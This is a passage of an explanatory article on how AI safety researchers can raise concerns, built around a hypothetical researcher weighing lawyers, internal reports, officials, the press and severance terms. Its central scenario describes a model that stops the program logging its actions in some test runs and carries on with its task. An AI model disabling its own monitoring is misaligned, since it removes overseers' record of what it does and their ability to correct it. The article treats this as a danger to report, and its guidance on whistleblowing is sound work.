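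Dean left Google in August 2026, although Pichai tried to keep him. There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) described a difficult year at DeepMind, with delayed models, departures of prominent staff and the dispute over defence contracts. Even if his departure hurt Google, it came too late to affect the contract. A threat to resign works best before the decision, when the company can still keep the employee by changing its plans.

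Most employees are not prominent enough to exert much pressure alone, so they need to act in groups, which has become harder to organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. If the companies are right, resignations will worry them less. Employees also lose leverage when every rival has signed the same kind of contract, because an objector can't easily find a comparable job without the same problem.

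Turner concluded that people with strong ethical commitments don't reliably stand firm under pressure, so he doesn't think the answer is to find braver scientists. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

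## How would a researcher choose a route, step by step?

Until companies accept binding contracts and outside review, a researcher has to use the routes that exist now. The order matters because she can still decide to do nothing after consulting a lawyer, but she can't take back a story she has given to a newspaper.

Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, tests models for a frontier developer in San Francisco. Six weeks before a release, she finds that in 12 of 400 test runs the new model stopped the program that records its actions and then carried on with its task. The evidence is in confidential logs. No law plainly forbids the release, and in its published safety plan the company promises only "appropriate monitoring". She signed an NDA when she joined. She earns $400,000 a year and has $1.5 million in vested units and $900,000 in unvested ones, of which $75,000 vests each quarter.

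Her case is general information, not legal advice. A different contract, state or country could change the answer at almost every step.

| Step | What she gains | What she risks | What she can't undo | When she moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the concern with a colleague | A check for mistakes, perhaps a witness | Gossip | The colleague knows who raised it | The colleague can't explain the runs either |
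| See a lawyer | Private advice on what the law protects | Fees and a few days | Very little | She knows which reports are probably safe |
| Read the contract and equity terms | The price of each later step | Almost nothing | Nothing | She has a list of sums and deadlines |
| Write to the company | A quick fix, or proof that she warned it | Promotion, possibly her job | Managers know her view | She gets no adequate answer by a set date |
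| Report to an official | Someone who may be able to demand the logs | Her job and legal fees | The company may start looking for the source | The official declines or the release is close |
| Resign or speak publicly | Public attention | Salary, unvested equity, a lawsuit | Both the resignation and the words | This is the last step |

If Ruth thought that people might get hurt this week, or that managers would delete the logs, she could go straight from her lawyer to an official. California law doesn't require her to complain internally first.

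### Checking whether she is right

Ruth starts by writing down, on the company's own system, what she saw and what she only infers. The model stopped the logging program in 12 runs, and she is guessing that it was trying to escape supervision. She also lists what would prove her wrong, such as the program crashing by itself, or the test giving the model administrator rights that it won't have after release.

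She takes this note to a colleague who already has permission to see the logs. Showing the logs to a friend on another team could break the company's access rules and give it a reason to discipline her before she has reported anything. The colleague might repeat the test with ordinary permissions and find that the model still stops the program in 3 of 400 runs. At a million customer runs a day, that rate would mean 7,500 unrecorded runs daily, though artificial tests often differ from normal use.

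This conversation may not count as a protected disclosure, because the colleague has no power to fix the problem. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November 2026, argues that two employees who act together gain legal protection, and that many safety issues are also workplace issues. That protection would help Ruth more with a joint complaint about staffing than with a warning about the model itself.

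If nobody with access will discuss the runs, Ruth can put a question to outside experts through the service that AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes. She submits it anonymously over Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI's staff help her refine it, recruit independent experts and pass their answers back. AIWI suggests that she keep confidential facts out of the question by considering whether a knowledgeable teammate could tell where it came from. Ruth therefore can't mention the logging program. She could ask how reliable monitoring should be before a release, but the answer would be more general. Answers can take several weeks, and she has only six, so she should look for a lawyer at the same time.

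### Finding her own lawyer

The company's lawyers represent the company, so Ruth needs her own lawyer, one licensed in California who knows both whistleblower law and equity disputes. She should see that lawyer before she signs, copies or discloses anything.

Legal privilege normally keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer secret if the client is seeking legal advice. Ruth can lose it by forwarding the advice to a friend or by emailing her lawyer from a work computer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged, because she had sent them from a work computer after her employer warned that it might monitor its computers.

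Ruth's first message should contain only an outline. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide to a legal defence fund, advises people to leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to their employer. Trade-secret law protects confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected violation, but Ruth doesn't have a lawyer yet. Once she does, the lawyer can work out how much she may safely say about the logs.

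A good lawyer will look for a violation Ruth has missed, perhaps in the safety plan or in what the company told investors. AIWI's *Contact Hub* suggests that a company that fails to use reasonable safeguards could be liable under existing computer-crime laws, particularly if it knew how people were misusing its models. That argument would be weak in Ruth's case because nobody has misused this model yet. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, the lawyer can also bring in a technical expert under privilege, which gives Ruth more protection than asking an expert directly.

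### Leaving the logs where they are

Copying the logs in case the company deletes them is often the most legally dangerous thing Ruth could do. It may breach her contract and the company's security rules, and the company could accuse her of taking trade secrets even if she never showed the files to anyone. Downloads also leave a trace, so if the company wants to dismiss her for her warning, she will have given it a genuine reason that it can prove in court.

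Copying can also reduce what she would win. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employee had copied confidential financial papers because she feared losing her job. The US Supreme Court let her discrimination claim continue, but said that an employee in her position generally can't get the job back, and that compensation for lost pay should normally stop on the day the employer learns of the misconduct.

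Judges sometimes sympathise with people who copy files. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge in San Diego allowed a bank's former auditor to argue that he had taken documents to report suspected wrongdoing. But he had to make that argument in court, after the bank had sued him. If Ruth's lawyer thinks the company is about to destroy evidence, the lawyer may advise a narrow exception, but Ruth shouldn't make that decision alone.

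Lawyers usually suggest safer ways to preserve the evidence:

- She reports the problem inside the company with a link to the logs, so that the company's own records show what it knew and when.
- She tells her lawyer from memory where the logs are, who can open them and how long the company normally keeps them. An agency can then demand the right files.
- She keeps papers that belong to her, such as her contract and equity statements. California also gives employees a right to copies of their personnel records and of employment documents they have signed.
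- She doesn't delete anything or set messages about the matter to disappear, because a court may assume that she was hiding something.

She also shouldn't photograph her screen, send files to her private email or paste them into a chatbot. Mark MacGann, who gave journalists a large collection of Uber files, said in a webinar reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that companies now watch their staff too closely for anyone to carry out suitcases of hard drives as he did.

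### Pricing each choice

Ruth and her lawyer next read the NDA, the equity plan and any later amendments. They look for the definition of confidential information, exceptions for reports to the government, an arbitration clause, and the events that let the company cancel equity.

The obvious cost of resigning now is her $900,000 in unvested units. Waiting until the next vesting date would save $75,000 of that, but if the date falls after the release, she will have missed the time when the company could most easily change its plans.

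Her vested units could be at greater risk. Some equity plans let a company cancel them after a dismissal for "cause", and a plan might define cause to include a breach of the NDA. A careless disclosure could then put $1.5 million at risk, twenty times what she gains by staying another quarter. She also needs to know who controls tender offers, because she can't use the units to pay a lawyer unless she can sell them.

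### Writing to the company

Ruth now writes to her manager and to whoever can delay the release. She describes the 12 runs, links to the logs, mentions her colleague's repeat test and asks for a specific change, such as moving the logging program to a computer that the model can't reach. She asks for an answer within a week.

The email should also explain why she thinks the problem is serious. California's protection for reports of danger requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so writing only that "monitoring looks weak" might not be enough. If she honestly believes that an unmonitored model could attack a power grid, she should say how. If she thinks the release would break the safety plan, she should quote the sentence it would violate. Exaggeration would make her easier to dismiss as an alarmist.

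She could use the company's anonymous channel instead, but few people have seen these logs, so managers might guess who wrote the report. If they then dismissed her, she would also have to prove that they knew it was hers. A signed email exposes her more but gives her much better evidence. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises against internal channels, but she has a strong reason to use one, because moving the logging program may be a quick fix.

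The company may have a good answer, such as that a second monitor, which Ruth didn't know about, recorded all 12 runs. She should then ask to see the evidence and stop there if it holds up. An answer that the team "takes safety seriously" gives her nothing to check, so she should ask once more and then move on.

If the company works with an outside evaluator, Ruth can request written permission to show it the runs. She shouldn't infer permission from the company's public promises. Koch and two co-writers note in their 2026 commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days after its president signed an accord that included working with outside evaluators.

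### An official or a reporter

Ruth's most natural official recipient is California's Attorney General, whom SB 53 names. Her lawyer can send a confidential letter that gives the release date in the first line, describes the danger and says where the logs are. The letter doesn't have to include the logs. The office may still decide it can't act against a lawful release.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, also urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential online portal and lists laws her office could use, including those on data security and hacking. But SB 53 doesn't name New York's Attorney General, so it may not protect Ruth if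 she reports a danger that breaks no law to that office. If she thinks the company misled its investors, she can report it to the SEC, which accepts anonymous tips from people who have a lawyer.

Telling a reporter has very different consequences from telling an official, even if Ruth uses the same words. An official may be able to demand the logs, question managers and keep a trade secret from competitors, while a reporter can't compel the company to produce anything. The California laws that protect many reports to officials don't cover the press, so the company could dismiss Ruth and sue her for breach of contract. Attackers can also read any useful technical detail in the story.

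California's shield law helps reporters keep their sources secret, but it doesn't stop a company from checking which employees opened a file. The advantage of going to the press is speed, since a newspaper might publish within days while an agency might take months. That speed could matter if the release is on Friday, but it wouldn't reduce Ruth's legal risk.

### Leaving, and what she can say

If Ruth resigned before the release, she would lose access to the people who could delay it. She could also weaken a retaliation claim. A court usually treats a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer made working conditions intolerable, so she should talk to her lawyer before she resigns. She would still have good reason to leave if she were unwilling to help release the model or had run out of people to persuade.

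A public statement can express an opinion and make a demand without including confidential facts. Ruth could write that no company should release a model until outsiders have checked that people can monitor it. She shouldn't write that something in last month's tests changed her mind, because that would reveal that the tests found a problem. Even a list of questions can reveal confidential information if only an insider would think to ask them. Her lawyer should read the final text, including any replies she has prepared for journalists.

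The statement will be less persuasive without the logs. If officials already have her report, she can call for an investigation without publishing the evidence herself, though she should ask her lawyer whether to reveal that the report exists.

### Exit terms worth asking for

Suppose the company offers Ruth $150,000 in severance pay if she signs a release of claims and a non-disparagement clause within a week. If her vested units are safe either way, refusing costs her $150,000. The company wants her signature, so she can bargain. She should ask for:

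- **An express exception for reports to officials.** An exception for disclosures "protected by law" adds little, because it leaves out the lawful dangers that worry her. Better wording would cover good-faith reports of risks to public safety to any government body or legislator, whether or not a law has been broken, without notice to the company.
- **No ban on criticism, or a much narrower one.** It could cover only statements she knows to be false, and end after a year.
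- **Mutual terms.** If she can't criticise the company, its executives shouldn't be able to criticise her. But a mutual clause still silences her, and OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff left such clauses in force.
- **Freedom to reveal the agreement.** People can then see why she isn't commenting.
- **Equity in writing.** The company should confirm that she keeps her vested units and can join tender offers on the same terms as other former staff.
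- **Time to take advice.** She could ask for 21 days, which federal law already gives many workers over 40 who are asked to waive age-discrimination claims.

She should also find out what her retaliation claim might be worth before she gives it up. California employers can't make her sign a release to get wages she has already earned.

### Who can help, and who pays

Several nonprofits advise people in Ruth's position, usually for free, and they generally don't require a clear violation of law. AIWI reports that Psst has significant experience with concerns about conduct that may not be illegal.

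| Organisation | What it offers | Who pays | Are conversations privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | Anonymous questions to experts; referrals | Free to the researcher | No |
| Psst.org | Legal advice, an encrypted "Safe", some grants | Free to the researcher | Yes, when she seeks legal advice |
| The Signals Network | Legal, media and security help; grants | Free to the researcher | Yes, with its lawyers |
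| Whistleblower Aid | Legal, security and media help, but no grants | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award | Yes, with its lawyers |
| Government Accountability Project | Legal representation | Greatly reduced fees, sometimes free | Yes, with its lawyers |
| National Whistleblower Center | Guides to the law; referrals to private lawyers | The referral is free, but the lawyer may charge | With the lawyer; she should ask before telling the centre anything |
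| LASST legal defence fund | Grants for US legal costs; some free advice | The fund, if it accepts the case | Yes, with its lawyers |

Ruth should check that each service is still running. AIWI's comparison page, last changed in November 2025, lists the LASST fund as available, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry from April 2026, marks it inactive. The directory may be wrong, so Ruth could email LASST to find out.

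According to Psst, the Safe lets her ask for a lawyer immediately, wait until someone else deposits a similar concern, or store a dated note that nobody else reads. A match could show that her worry isn't isolated, but it might never come, so with six weeks left she should ask for a lawyer. Psst ties privilege to a request for legal advice, so a purely private note is less certain to be protected. Uploading confidential details could also breach her NDA. TIME points out that the Safe is slightly more vulnerable to attack than an app like Signal because it runs in a browser, and that privilege protects her only from people who respect the law.

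Financial help is limited too. AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, well below the cost of a large trade-secret case. The LASST fund doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial need, but it prefers to pay after they have incurred the expense, and it doesn't cover rent. According to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, that fund can help with living costs and processes applications in only a day or two, but it can't support someone for years. AIWI's *Psst.org* also lists help with living expenses, decided case by case. None of these funds promises to replace Ruth's $400,000 salary or her equity.

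The funds that AIWI lists also won't support someone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking, which is another reason to leave the logs alone. Some private lawyers work for a share of a government award, but Ruth's case may never lead to one. With a flat fee, she would at least know the price in advance, although the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide, warns that flat fees don't suit long cases.

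AIWI recommends approaching one organisation first, so that fewer people know about the case, and several at once only if time is short. Ruth should use a personal device with no work software on it, and send no documents in her first message.

### If she worked somewhere else

In New York, Ruth wouldn't have to show a risk of mass casualties, but the law would usually require her to tell a supervisor, as she would in the internal email, before she went to an official. In London, she could report a danger to anyone's health or safety and get free advice from the charity Protect, which handles about 3,000 cases a year. In Dublin or Berlin, her lawyer would first look for a breach of the EU's AI Act, and she might be able to go to the press if the authorities did nothing within the legal time limit. If her right to live in any of these places depended on her job, she would need an immigration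 lawyer before she sent the first email.
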